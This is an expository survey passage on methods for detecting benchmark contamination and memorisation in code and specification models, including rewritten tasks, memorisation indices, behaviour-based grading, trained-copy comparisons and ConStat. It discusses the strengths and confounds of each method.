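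Dong and colleagues tested the method by training models on benchmark tasks up to 20 times, then using it to identify which tasks the models had been trained on. It was right 71.5% of the time on code, compared with 56.3% for the best alternative. They also reported strong evidence that ChatGPT had been trained on HumanEval.

*No Memorization, No Detection* (Sela, 2026) found that the method often fails on small models. Sela trained models with 70 million to 410 million parameters on a mix that included some benchmark tasks, then sampled 50 answers per task. The table gives the accuracy of two detection methods on HumanEval for the largest model, where guessing would score 50%. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, here the task description, so low perplexity corresponds to a high log-likelihood.

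| Parameters trained | Times each task appeared | Repeated answers | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 million | 10 | 50% | 67% |
| 25 million | 1 | 50% | 59% |
| 25 million | 10 | 84% | 100% |
| All 405 million | 1 | 52% | 64% |
| All 405 million | 10 | 72% | 100% |

Across HumanEval and two mathematics benchmarks, the repeated-answer method exceeded 55% accuracy in only 7 of 27 conditions, even though Sela chose the cut-off that gave it the best result on the test examples. Perplexity exceeded 55% in 26 conditions. The repeated-answer method worked only when training had made the model reproduce answers nearly word for word. Larger models may behave differently, but Sela's results show that varied answers don't rule out training on a task.

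One HumanEval task is to count the even and odd digits in an integer. With 25 million trained parameters, the model wrote the same correct program twice, using the names `even_count` and `odd_count`. With 0.8 million, it wrote two different wrong programs, one of which used the same names. The model may have learned the names from the ten copies it was trained on, but it could also have taken them from the function's name, `even_odd_count`.

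In *Cross-Context Verification*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 attempt nine SWE-bench Verified tasks in five separate sessions each, with its randomness setting at zero and only the issue text provided. On each of the two Django issues that OpenAI had also probed, the model gave the same answer all five times. Its answer to the username-query issue matched the human fix exactly, and its answer to the username-pattern issue matched closely, although it couldn't see Django's code.

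Opus 4.6 wrote five different versions of the code for the Astropy issue whose old comment Opus 4.5 had quoted. On another Astropy task, its answers were almost identical but unlike the human fix. Song suggests that the model had memorised a different solution, but it could also have a consistent way of solving that problem.

Song reports a score that perfectly separates memorised from reasoned answers, but this result is partly circular. After the experiment, Song moved one task out of the memorised group and another into it because of how much the answers varied, and the score is based partly on that variation. The two Django fixes are also very short, so a model has fewer opportunities to vary its answer.

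### The same behaviour in different code

A model can also recall what a program does but write the code differently. Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, looked for this by comparing models before and after a stage of training that included the functions in question. The earlier version was the reference model.

Both versions received the code before a function and its opening line, but no description of what it should do. An AI coding agent then ran the original function and each model's version on about ten inputs and compared their results, including errors and changes to files. Meeus and colleagues counted a function as functionally memorised if it met three conditions:

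- The later model's code behaved like the original on at least 80% of the inputs.
- Its text was not a near copy, meaning that its BLEU score was below 0.75.
- The reference model's code did not reach the 80% mark.

In one example, the original function contained fixed values for particular cities. The later model rearranged the code so much that its BLEU score against the original was only 0.26, yet the rearranged code gave the same results as the original on 80% of the inputs. The reference model's code gave the same results on none. Nobody could work out the city values from the function's opening line, so convention is unlikely to explain the match.

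Depending on the model and programming language, between 0.3% and 3.4% of the functions met all three conditions. Meeus and colleagues had selected functions with distinctive logic, so these rates do not apply to code in general. The 0.75 limit also allows considerable overlap in the text, so some cases were rewritten less thoroughly than the city example.

Textual and behavioural checks mostly flagged different functions. For the largest model, text similarity missed 92.2% of the functions that the behavioural test flagged, and 66.9% of the functions with similar text did not behave like the original, often because the overlap was in standard code or comments. Syntax trees were also not a good substitute for running the code. An AI judge did better, finding 68% of the behavioural matches with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

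The reference model was essential because, even without the later training, it reproduced the behaviour of up to 6.3% of functions in C code, which it could infer or had trained on similar code for. The comparison is imperfect, since the later model had trained on much more than these functions and may have become better at programming in general. Leaving out the descriptions reduces that problem but doesn't remove it.

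Models were also more likely to memorise what a function does when the training data contained many versions of the same logic. Python functions that the largest model reproduced in new code had an average of 83 counterparts with similar meaning but different text, compared with 14 for functions it didn't reproduce. A model trained on many reworded solutions to a benchmark task might likewise learn the method without learning any one program.

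This test doesn't directly apply to an ordinary benchmark. When a description states the whole task, every correct program has to behave like the reference solution, whether or not the model remembers that solution. Matching behaviour is evidence of memory only if the prompt doesn't specify that behaviour, as in Karmakar and colleagues' prompts without an objective.

### What a match or a difference can show

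A detail shared by the generated code and the original solution is strong evidence of memory if it is arbitrary, the prompt doesn't supply it, and a comparable model that hasn't seen the solution rarely produces it. Even then, the shared detail doesn't show how much memory raised the model's score. Zhang and colleagues therefore combine similarity to the original solution with the drop in accuracy on rewritten tasks in a single index.

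If the new program shares no distinctive text with the old one, this shows only that the model didn't copy it word for word on that attempt. The model may still have recalled the method, as in the city example, or changed the names because the prompt did. Similarity to the old program is easier to interpret when the rewritten task makes that program wrong, because a model that follows the new description then has a reason to write something else.

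## Changing the requirement under familiar wording

Suppose a task asks for the smallest number in a list, and a researcher changes one word so that it asks for the largest. A model that recalls the old solution will still write a program that returns the smallest, a mistake the researcher could predict before running the model. After a paraphrase, the old solution is still correct, so a model that repeats it will pass. If the model fails, its program might crash, skip a condition or return the wrong item, but the error won't come from repeating the old solution.

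Researchers can run each program that fails the new tests on the original task's tests as well. If it passes them all, it solves the original task. The tests need varied inputs, since a program that returns the first item of a list also returns the smallest when the list is `[3, 8]`. Codex gave answers to the original tasks on numpy-100, as it did in some of its 17 failures out of 20 on HackerRank.

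The new tests also have to reject the old program. *ALGOBENCH* (Song, Cai and Zhao, 2026) rewrote programming-contest problems so that the original algorithm would give wrong answers or take too long. An original problem might ask for sums over parts of a fixed list, which a program can compute quickly by storing running totals. If the new version lets the list change between queries, the stored totals go out of date. The old solution still passed on 3.2% of the new problems, compared with 38.7% when the rewriting process left out the check that the old solution fails.

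They also sorted 400 of GPT-4o's failed programs by hand. The model had used the old algorithm in 42.3% of them, and only 9.0% failed because of ordinary bugs. These figures need some caution because one of the study's tables gives GPT-4o's pass@1 on the new problems as 50.0% and another gives it as 72.7%. Using the old algorithm also doesn't necessarily mean the model recalled a particular solution, since a programmer who knows about running totals might try them first on a problem they had never seen.

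### From an edited solution to a new description

Zhang and colleagues changed the requirements of every task in MBPP+ and BigCodeBench. They started from the code and derived the description from it:

1. GPT-5 changes one core element of the reference solution's logic. It may not add `if` statements or simply rename variables, and the new task should be about as hard as the old one.
2. It updates the description to match the new code, keeping the inputs and as much of the original phrasing as possible. It changes the function's name slightly if the old one would be misleading.
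3. If the code and the description disagree, it revises one of them.
4. GPT-5 then acts as a judge. It scores the difficulty and the match between description and code out of five, and accepts or rejects the task.
5. The new reference solution has to pass the new tests.

When the rewrite starts from the code, a working program exists before GPT-5 describes the task. A rewriter who starts from the description may end up asking for something much harder to program.

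One BigCodeBench task asks for the k largest numbers in a randomly generated list, and its changed version asks for the k smallest. The reference solution replaces `heapq.nlargest` with `heapq.nsmallest` but still stores the result as `largest_numbers`. An MBPP+ task asks for the nth decagonal number, which comes from counting dots in nested ten-sided figures and equals `4 * n * n - 3 * n`. The changed version uses twelve-sided figures, so the solution becomes `5 * n * n - 4 * n`. When n is 3, the original answer is 27 and the new one is 33.

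Qwen2.5-Coder-32B solved both original tasks and failed both changed ones. Zhang and colleagues print the descriptions and reference solutions for these cases, but not the failed programs. If the model returned 27 for the twelve-sided figures, that would suggest it was solving the original task. It could also have failed by using a wrong formula for a less familiar shape, which would not be evidence of memorisation.

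### The Harmful Memorization Index

Zhang and colleagues combine two measurements into one figure for each model. The relative accuracy drop is the share of the original pass@1 that the model loses on the changed tasks, with any gain counted as zero:

relative drop = max(0, 1 − pass@1 on changed tasks / pass@1 on original tasks)

The mean similarity measures how closely the model's code for the changed tasks resembles the original reference solutions. It gives equal weight to edit similarity and syntax-tree similarity. The Harmful Memorization Index is the product of the two:

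index = mean similarity × relative drop

Llama-3.1-8B, for example, solved 351 of the 1,140 original BigCodeBench tasks (30.8%). Its relative drop was 0.4444, which means it solved 195 of the changed tasks. The mean similarity of its code to the old solutions was 0.2132, so its index is 0.2132 × 0.4444 = 0.0947.

The index should be high only when a model fails and its code resembles the old solution. But both factors are averages over the whole benchmark, so the failures and the similar code may come from different tasks. In the invented example below, two models solve all ten original tasks and fail five of the changed ones.

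| | Similarity on failed tasks | Similarity on passed tasks | Index | Per-task index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Model B | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

The per-task index in the last column corrects this. For each task, it takes the similarity if the model solved the original and failed the changed version, and zero otherwise. It then averages these values over all tasks. Model A's failed attempts mostly resemble the old solutions, unlike Model B's.

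Model B is plausible because GPT-5 changes only one element of each solution, so a correct program for the changed task may be almost identical to the old one. A model that correctly writes `nsmallest` where the old solution had `nlargest` gets a high similarity score. The per-task index doesn't count that success, but it would count a program that made the correct change and failed because of an unrelated bug. Running failed programs on the old tests would distinguish this kind of failure from one where the model solved the old task instead.

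### Model size and kinds of edit

The table gives pass@1 for the general-purpose Qwen2.5 models, along with their index on BigCodeBench. Zhang and colleagues calculate the index only for models that solve at least 10% of the original tasks, because a small change in a very low score can produce a large relative drop.

| Parameters | MBPP+ original | MBPP+ changed | BigCodeBench original | BigCodeBench changed | BigCodeBench index |
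|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 40.2% | 29.4% | 9.5% | 3.2% | – |
| 1.5 billion | 57.7% | 45.5% | 22.8% | 9.6% | 0.144 |
| 3 billion | 62.4% | 56.1% | 31.3% | 16.5% | 0.140 |
| 7 billion | 68.5% | 62.7% | 38.0% | 19.6% | 0.130 |
| 14 billion | 70.4% | 67.5% | 38.9% | 24.6% | 0.084 |
| 32 billion | 75.1% | 77.2% | 44.0% | 27.0% | 0.114 |

On MBPP+, the larger models' scores drop less, and the largest model does slightly better on the changed tasks than on the originals. If recall caused these drops, the larger models would have to recall less. That would be surprising, since the larger model in the earlier translation experiment gained far more from contamination. Larger models may follow descriptions more accurately, in which case they could remember an old solution and still write the new one.

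BigCodeBench shows no such recovery, as the model with 1.5 billion parameters loses 13 points and the one with 32 billion loses 17. The relative drop still falls from 0.58 to 0.39 because the larger model starts from a higher score. The four Llama models show the same contrast between the benchmarks, with an index below 0.01 on MBPP+ and about 0.09 on BigCodeBench.

Zhang and colleagues also sorted the changes by type. These are the results for the Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters, for types with at least 50 tasks.

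| Type of change | Example | MBPP+ | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component swap | A sum becomes a maximum | 75.0% to 71.2% | 38.2% to 26.7% |
| Constraint change | A different limit or text pattern | 64.0% to 48.8% | 40.5% to 27.0% |
| Data transformation | Take logarithms first | 70.7% to 65.5% | 39.7% to 21.8% |
| Logic reversal | A maximum becomes a minimum | 72.1% to 80.9% | 44.0% to 28.0% |
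| Workflow modification | An extra compression step | Too few tasks | 30.0% to 18.0% |

Reversing the logic is the clearest test, because the new answer is the opposite of the old one. The model solved more of the reversed tasks than of the originals on MBPP+, so it can't have been returning many old answers there. Its largest loss on BigCodeBench came from changes to how the data is prepared. Some of these add a step to the program, which probably makes the task somewhat harder. The index differs little between types of change on BigCodeBench. Averaged over the Qwen2.5 models, it ranges from 0.12 to 0.16 across the types, and it varies by about as much between models.

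These losses are larger than those in the rewording control described earlier. On MBPP+, the mean relative drop was 0.000 when GPT-5 only reworded the descriptions and 0.118 when it changed a requirement. On BigCodeBench, the figures were 0.054 and 0.459.

But the reworded tasks kept their original tests, whereas the changed BigCodeBench tasks needed new ones, so the control can't reveal faults in the new tests. It also doesn't require the model to detect that the task has changed. The remaining loss could come from recall, but also from bad tests, harder tasks or a general weakness at following unusual instructions.

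### What supervised training did to the index

The strongest evidence about what the index measures comes from an experiment in which Zhang and colleagues trained models on four-fifths of the BigCodeBench tasks and calculated the index on the other fifth (228 tasks).

They trained Llama-3.1-8B in two ways, starting from the same model each time. In supervised training, the model learned to reproduce the reference solution to each task description. In proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a form of reinforcement learning, it wrote its own programs and received rewards for those that passed the tests. The numbers of solved tasks below are calculated from the published rates.

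| Llama-3.1-8B | Originals solved | Changed tasks solved | Relative drop | Mean similarity | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 59 | 37 | 0.373 | 0.192 | 0.072 |
| After supervised training | 63 | 35 | 0.444 | 0.409 | 0.182 |
| After PPO | 61 | 39 | 0.360 | 0.222 | 0.080 |

Supervised training multiplied the index by about 2.5, but the model had not trained on any of the 228 tasks. The increase therefore can't come from newly memorised solutions to those tasks, so the index can't serve as a measure of how much the model has memorised them.

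Most of the increase comes from similarity, which more than doubled. If the relative drop had stayed the same, the index would still have reached 0.152. The relative drop changed because the model solved four more originals and two fewer changed tasks, which is well within the range of chance.

Similarity most likely jumped because the model picked up the benchmark's style. BigCodeBench's reference solutions share features, such as a function called `task_func`, and a model that practises reproducing hundreds of them will probably write new programs in the same style. Its code then looks more like every reference solution in the benchmark, including those it has never seen. PPO trained the model on the same benchmark without rewarding resemblance to the reference code, and similarity rose by only 0.03, which fits this explanation. Comparing the model's programs with the solutions to unrelated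 BigCodeBench tasks would test it directly. If that similarity also doubled, style would be the cause.

Results for code-specialised models also suggest that similarity and failure can vary separately. On BigCodeBench, the Qwen2.5-Coder models had a mean similarity of 0.32, compared with 0.27 for the general-purpose versions, but their relative drops were comparable.

Supervised training may also make a model less flexible. *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes models that memorise too much during this kind of training. They keep about the same test accuracy but cope less well with altered or unfamiliar problems and give less varied answers. Something similar may have happened to Qwen2.5-Coder-7B in Zhang and colleagues' study. A later checkpoint solved four more of the 228 original tasks than the checkpoint with the best validation loss, while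 the index rose from 0.186 to 0.222.

Zhang and colleagues first posted the paper in March 2025, and their earlier versions describe the results as memorisation. In the latest version, they say the index measures only a behaviour, in which the model fails to adapt to a changed task and writes code close to the old solution. They say the index can't show whether a task was in the training data, and that its increase after supervised training does not reflect memory of the test tasks. That reading is more defensible, although "memorization" remains in the title and in the name of the index.

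### Other ways to arrive at the old answer

A model may write a program that passes all the old tests without having memorised the old task. One changed MBPP+ task asks whether all the items in a list equal a given word, ignoring capitalisation. The original has no rule about capitalisation, so a model that overlooks the rule will write the old program even if it has never seen the old task. The same can happen whenever a rewriter adds a condition to a task.

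A model can also give the old answer out of habit, without having memorised the task. *MatheMagic* (2025) changed the rules of arithmetic and gave models examples of the new rules, but the models still returned the ordinary answer more often than chance would explain. They had evidently learned normal arithmetic very well, which doesn't require memorising any particular problem. Similarly, a code model may sort from smallest to largest because most programs do, whatever the original benchmark task required.

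A badly written rewrite can also cause a model to give the old answer. *ReverseMath* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reversed mathematics problems, so that a number from the question became the answer and the old answer became part of the question. On reversed problems from GSM8K, a set of school word problems, 1.4% of the models' answers matched the old one. In a cruder version, which often left the old question in the text beside the new one, 5.7% matched. The extra matches probably come from models answering the old question.

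In one of these problems, a model worked out the correct new answer, −1, but rejected it because a number of feet can't be negative. It then wrote a false calculation, 100 − |−1| = 20, which gave the original answer. Zhao and colleagues see this as a sign of memorisation. But a reversed problem states the old answer as a known fact, so the model could have taken 20 from the problem text. The rewrite also made the mistake more likely because its correct answer was a negative number of feet.

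Models mostly gave old answers less often on newer benchmarks. The rate was 2.9% on MATH-500 (2021) and 0.2% on AgentCoMa (2026). Memorisation would produce this pattern, since models have had less chance to train on newer problems. But the benchmarks also differ in the kinds of question they contain, and Zhao and colleagues call their evidence suggestive rather than conclusive.

A faulty rewrite can raise the Harmful Memorization Index even when the model doesn't return the old answer. One changed MBPP+ task is to return a number's binary digits in reverse order, and its new reference solution is `bin(n)[2:][::-1]`. For 8, this correctly gives `0001`. For −8, it gives `0001b`, because Python writes the number as `-0b1000` and the code removes only the first two characters. The expected outputs came from this solution, so a negative test input would make almost any sensible program fail.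 GPT-5's review mentioned specifying non-negative numbers in the description, but only as an optional change. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B failed this task after solving the original.

Several comparisons would help to separate these causes from memory:

- **Changing tasks in both directions.** Some originals would ask for the largest value and others for the smallest, and the rewrite would swap them. A model that recalls the originals should make mistakes in both directions. A model with a habit of returning the largest value should make them only when the new task asks for the smallest.
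- **Writing unpublished pairs of tasks.** The model would see only the changed version of each pair. If its program solves the unseen partner, memory can't be the reason. The rate of such errors estimates how often careless reading and habit produce an old answer, provided the new pairs resemble the benchmark's.
- **Giving the changed tasks to programmers who don't know the originals.** If they also write the old program, the description is probably at fault.

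Asking a model to reason before it writes code is a less reliable check. When Song and colleagues tried this, the share of Claude Haiku 4.5's failures that reused the old algorithm fell from 22.7% to 0.0%, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's rose from 3.6% to 14.5%. A fall could mean that the model read the task more carefully, or that its reasoning corrected a solution it had recalled.

When the models were shown the original problem alongside the new one, Gemini's share rose to 30.0%, while Haiku's fell to 12.1%. Many of the old algorithms Gemini used may have come from the prompt, so researchers need to keep the original task out of the model's input.

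The most direct test compares two versions of one model, only one of which was trained on the original tasks, much as Meeus and colleagues did for individual functions. Both versions would attempt the same changed tasks, and the researcher would count the programs that fail the new tests but pass the old ones. Careless reading, habit and faulty descriptions should affect both versions about equally, so if the version trained on the original tasks produced clearly more of these programs, that would suggest memorisation.

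## Separating memory from grading and added difficulty

When a model scores lower on a rewritten benchmark, the drop is the sum of four parts:

drop = lost recall + rewriting cost + grading effect + chance

Lost recall is the benefit of memorisation that the rewrite removes. Added difficulty is how much a model's score would drop on the new version even if it had never seen the original. A grading effect occurs when the rewrite changes which correct programs the grader accepts, for example because a test still calls a function by its old name. Chance covers random variation between attempts and in which tasks the benchmark contains.

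The three models in this invented example all lose 8 points.

| | Lost recall | Rewriting cost | Grading effect | Chance | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Model B | 0 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| Model C | 13 | −4 | 0 | −1 | 8 |

Model B has memorised nothing. Model C loses the most recall, but the rewrite happens to make its tasks easier, which hides part of the loss.

A researcher who tests one commercial model sees only the last column. Running more tasks and attempts shrinks the chance term, but no sample is large enough to separate the other three. Separating them requires information from outside the comparison, such as a second grading method or a model whose training data the researcher knows.

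Studies often assume that rewriting a question adds no difficulty. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reworded questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, on the stated assumption that a model relying purely on reasoning would show no drop in score. But some of the rewrites describe a person or thing indirectly instead of naming it, so a model first has to work out what the question is about. That extra step could lower the score even of a model that had never seen the original.

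Even a simple paraphrase can affect a model's score more than whether it has seen the task in training. In *Confounders in Instance Variation for the Analysis of Data Contamination*, Mehrbakhsh, Garigliotti and colleagues (2024) asked Llama 2 7B to add pairs of numbers, using seven wordings of the request. "Find the sum of" worked best, and "Perform an addition operation on the numerical values" worked worst. They then trained the model on 700 of 1,000 number pairs and tested it on all 1,000. For numbers of some lengths, the trained model did better on new pairs in an easy wording than on pairs it had trained on in a hard one. A drop in score caused by harder wording could therefore be mistaken for a sign of memorisation, while easier wording could hide memorisation.

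### Hidden required names

In *ALIAS*, Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues (2026) studied a case where the grading effect was the largest part of the drop. They used TLA+, a specification language that helps engineers find design errors before they build a system. The model checker TLC explores every state that a small version of the system can reach and checks the properties listed in a configuration file. Researchers can use TLC to confirm that a specification still works after they rename everything in it.

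The study covers 111 tasks from TLA+-Bench, a benchmark in which a model reads a plain-language description and writes the specification. Bisharat and colleagues replaced the names that the specifications' authors had chosen with random strings. Each string was the same length as the name it replaced, because TLA+ groups some conditions by the column in which they start. Replacing every matching word in the descriptions would have turned "Lamport's Bakery algorithm" into "Lamport's Yodacz algorithm", so they left lowercase words and module names unchanged unless the configuration file required them.

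Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5 each wrote five specifications for every version. Under the benchmark's own grading, Opus's score fell from 28.3% to 18.2% and GPT-5's from 9.2% to 7.0%. The usual interpretation is that about a third of Opus's correct answers depended on memory.

The Barrier task shows another possibility. Several processes wait for one another, each moving from state `b0` to `b1`, and when all have reached `b1` they return to `b0` together. The configuration file tells TLC to check properties called `TypeOK` and `BarrierProperty`. The description asks for a type condition and a barrier property but doesn't give either name. Both are therefore hidden required names, meaning that the grader requires them but the model is never given them.

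A model might guess the conventional name `TypeOK`, and perhaps `BarrierProperty`. After the renaming, the file requires `Octvcq` and `Bvwcdylhaazalut`, which no model can guess. All five of Opus's specifications for the renamed task failed, even though they behaved correctly.

The configuration files of 78 of the 111 tasks contain at least one hidden name, and 29 of those tasks have five or more. On the 78 tasks, Opus fell from 11.3% to zero. On the 33 tasks whose descriptions state every required name, it fell from 68.5% to 61.2%, a drop of 7.3 points (95% interval from a 2.4-point gain to an 18.2-point loss). Weighted by the number of tasks, the hidden-name group accounts for about 7.9 of the 10.1 points that Opus lost overall.

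Other code benchmarks have the same fault. OpenAI found a task in SWE-bench Verified, taken from the Python code checker Pylint, where the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. That name doesn't appear in the task description, so a working fix that uses another name fails. The tests enforced specific implementation details in 35.5% of the 138 tasks OpenAI audited. The share is probably lower across the whole benchmark, because the audit covered tasks that o3 often failed.

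Stating every required name in the task description would remove the problem, but in TLA+ it would also tell the model which properties to write, and choosing them is part of the task. Bisharat and colleagues recommend grading the specification's behaviour instead, or at least reporting results separately for tasks that leave out required names.

### Grading the same answers by behaviour

For their own behaviour-based grade, Bisharat and colleagues match the variables and constants in the model's specification to those in the reference solution, regardless of name. They then use TLC to check that the reference allows everything the model's system can do, and that the model's specification allows everything the reference does. Without the second check, a system that never changed state could pass, because the reference would allow everything it did.

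This grade works for 90 of the 111 tasks. It accepted all 90 renamed reference solutions and rejected all 105 versions with deliberate errors. Those errors were fairly easy to catch, since Bisharat and colleagues kept only errors that changed the number of states TLC could reach. The validation included no correct specifications structured differently from the references, so it is less certain how often the grade rejects those.

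| Model | Grade | Tasks | Original | Renamed | Drop in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | By name | 111 | 28.3% | 18.2% | 10.1 (5.0 to 15.7) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | By behaviour | 90 | 38.4% | 35.3% | 3.1 (−0.9 to 7.3) |
| GPT-5 | By name | 111 | 9.2% | 7.0% | 2.2 (−0.4 to 4.7) |
| GPT-5 | By behaviour | 90 | 10.9% | 10.9% | 0.0 (−3.6 to 3.3) |

The change in the set of tasks doesn't explain the smaller drops. On the same 90 tasks, grading by name gives drops of 10.4 points for Opus and 2.4 for GPT-5.

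Some answers passed when graded by name but failed when graded by behaviour. A few of these were correct specifications in a form the behaviour grading couldn't handle, such as 0 and 1 written as false and true. Others were wrong but had passed by name because the benchmark checks each property as the model defines it, so a model that defines `TypeOK` as "true" passes that check automatically. Counting all of these answers as correct raises Opus's drop to 5.1 points (0.4 to 10.2). Even then, grading accounts for about half of the original drop.

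The remaining drops are too uncertain to treat as zero. GPT-5's 90% interval lies within the study's 5-point equivalence margin, but 5 points is almost half of GPT-5's total score. Opus's interval extends past the margin.

A behaviour-based grade can also hide a model's memory of names. On the 64 hidden-name tasks that both grades cover, Opus passed the original version by name in 12.5% of attempts, and in those attempts it must usually have supplied the hidden names itself. It could have guessed some of them, since 77 of the 333 hidden names follow TLA+ conventions, or remembered them from the published files. In either case, the right name earns no credit under the behaviour grade. That is fair to a user who only needs a working specification, but it removes the advantage of remembering names as well as the unfair penalty for not knowing them.

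### Two copies trained on opposite halves

The drop in score that remains after fixing the grading is a mixture of lost recall and difficulty added by the rewriting. To separate the two, Bisharat and colleagues split the 111 tasks at random into halves of 55 and 56, then trained one copy of Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on each half. Each description appeared three times in training, together with its reference solution. Both copies were also trained on the same 292 other tasks from the benchmark.

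Every test task therefore had one copy of the model that had trained on it and one that hadn't. Each copy had trained on some of the test tasks but not the others, so a difference in the copies' general ability would largely cancel out.

The comparison uses a standard statistic called the difference in differences. For each task, let c be a copy's pass rate on the original version and r its pass rate on the renamed version. Then:

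difference in differences = average of (c − r) for the copy that saw the task − average of (c − r) for the copy that did not

If renaming makes the tasks harder by the same amount for both copies, subtracting one average from the other removes that added difficulty and leaves an estimate of lost recall. This estimate also equals the gain that training produces on the original tasks minus the gain it produces on the renamed ones.

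Under behavioural grading, training on a task raised Qwen's accuracy by 7.6 points on the original version and 4.2 points on the renamed version, a difference of 3.3 points in the unrounded data. Bisharat and colleagues repeated the experiment with Google's Gemma 4 31B.

| | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from training, original tasks | 7.6 (3.8 to 12.0) | 8.0 (3.6 to 12.9) |
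| Gain from training, renamed tasks | 4.2 (1.1 to 7.8) | 4.4 |
| Difference in differences | 3.3 (−0.2 to 7.3) | 3.6 (−0.9 to 8.2) |
| Drop on unseen tasks | 4.9 (2.0 to 8.4) | 1.3 (−2.0 to 4.9) |

Qwen lost about 8.2 points after renaming on the tasks it had trained on. About 4.9 of those points were also lost on unseen tasks, and the other 3.3 were an estimate of lost recall. Somebody who measured only the total drop might attribute all of it to memory and miss the 4.2 points of benefit from training that remained after renaming. Gemma lost 4.9 points on its seen tasks, and by these estimates most of that was lost recall. The split evidently can't be carried over from one model to another, at least with estimates this uncertain.

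Both intervals for the difference in differences include zero. Grading by name on 110 tasks gives 3.5 points for Qwen (0.4 to 6.9) and 5.8 for Gemma (1.5 to 10.5). Those intervals exclude zero, but part of the effect could come from memory of hidden names.

Random names also make specifications longer, because the model's tokenizer splits each one into several tokens. Renamed reference solutions averaged 1,630 tokens, compared with 1,457 for the originals, and Qwen's answers were limited to 1,024. This limit alone could have lowered Qwen's scores on the renamed tasks. But on the 43 tasks where no answer was cut off, Qwen's drop on unseen tasks was larger, at 9.8 points (3.7 to 16.3). Those tasks are also shorter, so the figure may not apply to the rest.

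"Unseen" here means unseen in this extra training. The specifications come from public GitHub projects, and Qwen and Gemma may have been trained on them earlier. If so, part of the 4.9 points could also be lost recall. Both copies also learned the benchmark's naming habits from the 292 shared tasks, which kept their original names. This helped them with original names but not with random ones. The difference in differences is less affected by these problems because they apply to both copies.

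### What the log-likelihood adds

Correctness is a coarse measure when models solve fewer than a quarter of the tasks, so Bisharat and colleagues also measured the average per-token log-likelihood of each reference solution. Training can raise this value even if the model never generates the solution, so every task contributes to the result.

Training on a task raised Qwen's average log-likelihood by 0.34 with the original names and 0.18 with the new ones. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, training made a typical token about 40% more likely with the original names and 20% more likely with the new ones. The difference in differences was 0.16 (0.13 to 0.19), and it was positive for all 110 tasks. For Gemma, the difference in differences was 0.15 (0.12 to 0.18).

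Some of that loss is unavoidable because the remembered names no longer appear. So Bisharat and colleagues repeated the calculation for Qwen on the keywords, operators and other text that renaming did not change. Training had raised the log-likelihood of this text by 0.31, and renaming removed only 0.07 of that gain. The new names disrupted memory of the surrounding structure, but more than three-quarters of the gain remained, so a model could still use that structure to solve a renamed task.

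This is clear evidence of memory and of its partial loss, but changes in log-likelihood cannot be converted into changes in pass@1. A gain of 0.34 could correspond to many more solved tasks or none.

The effect of training also depended on how each task was presented. A public project usually contains the specification file without the benchmark's description, so Bisharat and colleagues trained two more copies of Qwen on the raw files. Training on a file raised accuracy on its task by 2.7 points, though the interval just includes zero (−0.2 to 5.8). There was still an effect on log-likelihood, with a difference in differences of 0.08, half the earlier value. Exposure to matched pairs seems to help more than exposure to one half alone, as in Kocyigit and colleagues' translation experiment.

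In the raw-file experiment, Qwen's drop on unseen tasks was 0.4 points (−3.6 to 4.4), compared with 4.9 in the earlier experiment. Both experiments used the same model and renaming, so the estimated drop from rewriting also depends on the rest of the training. Each version came from a single training run, and the intervals don't include the variation between runs.

Bisharat and colleagues used light training throughout, with LoRA, a method that keeps a model's original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. Three passes through a task with LoRA may leave weaker memories than repeated exposure during a model's main training, though showing the model the exact test description probably makes the memory easier to use. Either way, subtracting Qwen's 4.9 points from a commercial model's drop would be a mistake. For Opus, it would give a negative figure for lost recall, −1.8 points.

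### Estimating the expected score from other models

Few researchers can train copies of the model they want to test. Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024), in *ConStat*, use other models for comparison instead. They run a set of reference models on both versions of a benchmark and fit a curve that converts a score on the rewritten version into the expected score on the original. The estimated inflation is the gap between the tested model's actual and expected scores on the original:

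inflation = original score − H(rewritten score)

To build the curve H, Dekoninck and colleagues rank the reference models separately on each version, pair the scores at the same rank, and smooth the result. If the fifth-best score is 50% on the rewritten version and 55% on the original, then H(50%) is about 55%. They estimate the uncertainty by bootstrapping over both the models and the questions.

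In their example, a model scores 72% on the original benchmark and 60% on the rewritten one, a drop of 12 points. But judging by the reference models, a model that scores 60% on the rewritten version should score only 37% on the original, because the rewritten version is much easier. The estimated inflation is therefore 72 minus 37, or 35 points, nearly three times the drop.

Dekoninck and colleagues tested the method on models they had deliberately trained on benchmark questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge. It detected 41 of the 46 models trained on the exact originals when it used paraphrased questions. When it used new questions of the same type, it detected 60 of 61 models, including models trained on paraphrases, and its estimates of score inflation closely tracked the true values. On GSM8K, the estimated inflation was on average 2.28 times as large with new questions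 as with paraphrases, which suggests that models keep much of the benefit of memorisation when questions are reworded.

ConStat needs reference models that haven't memorised the benchmark. If they have memorised it, their inflated scores become part of the curve used as a baseline, and the method detects only inflation beyond that level. Dekoninck and colleagues check each of their 20 reference models against the others, which can expose one unusual model but not memorisation common to all of them. Finding 20 clean models could be difficult for HumanEval, because its tasks are widely available on GitHub.

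The method also assumes that the tested model would respond to the rewrite in the same way as reference models with similar scores. This assumption can fail. Microsoft's Phi-2 scored 39.5 points higher on GSM8K than predicted from its score on another mathematics benchmark. Dekoninck and colleagues suspect that the format caused the gap, because GSM8K lets a model write out its reasoning and the other benchmark required a single-letter answer. Two versions of the same code benchmark should differ far less, but GPT-4o's revised HumanEval descriptions, discussed earlier, helped CodeLlama and hurt four similar models.

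A third difficulty arises when a new model scores above all the reference models, because the curve has no data in that range. Hidden required names are less of a problem for ConStat than for a simple comparison, because they lower the reference models' scores too.

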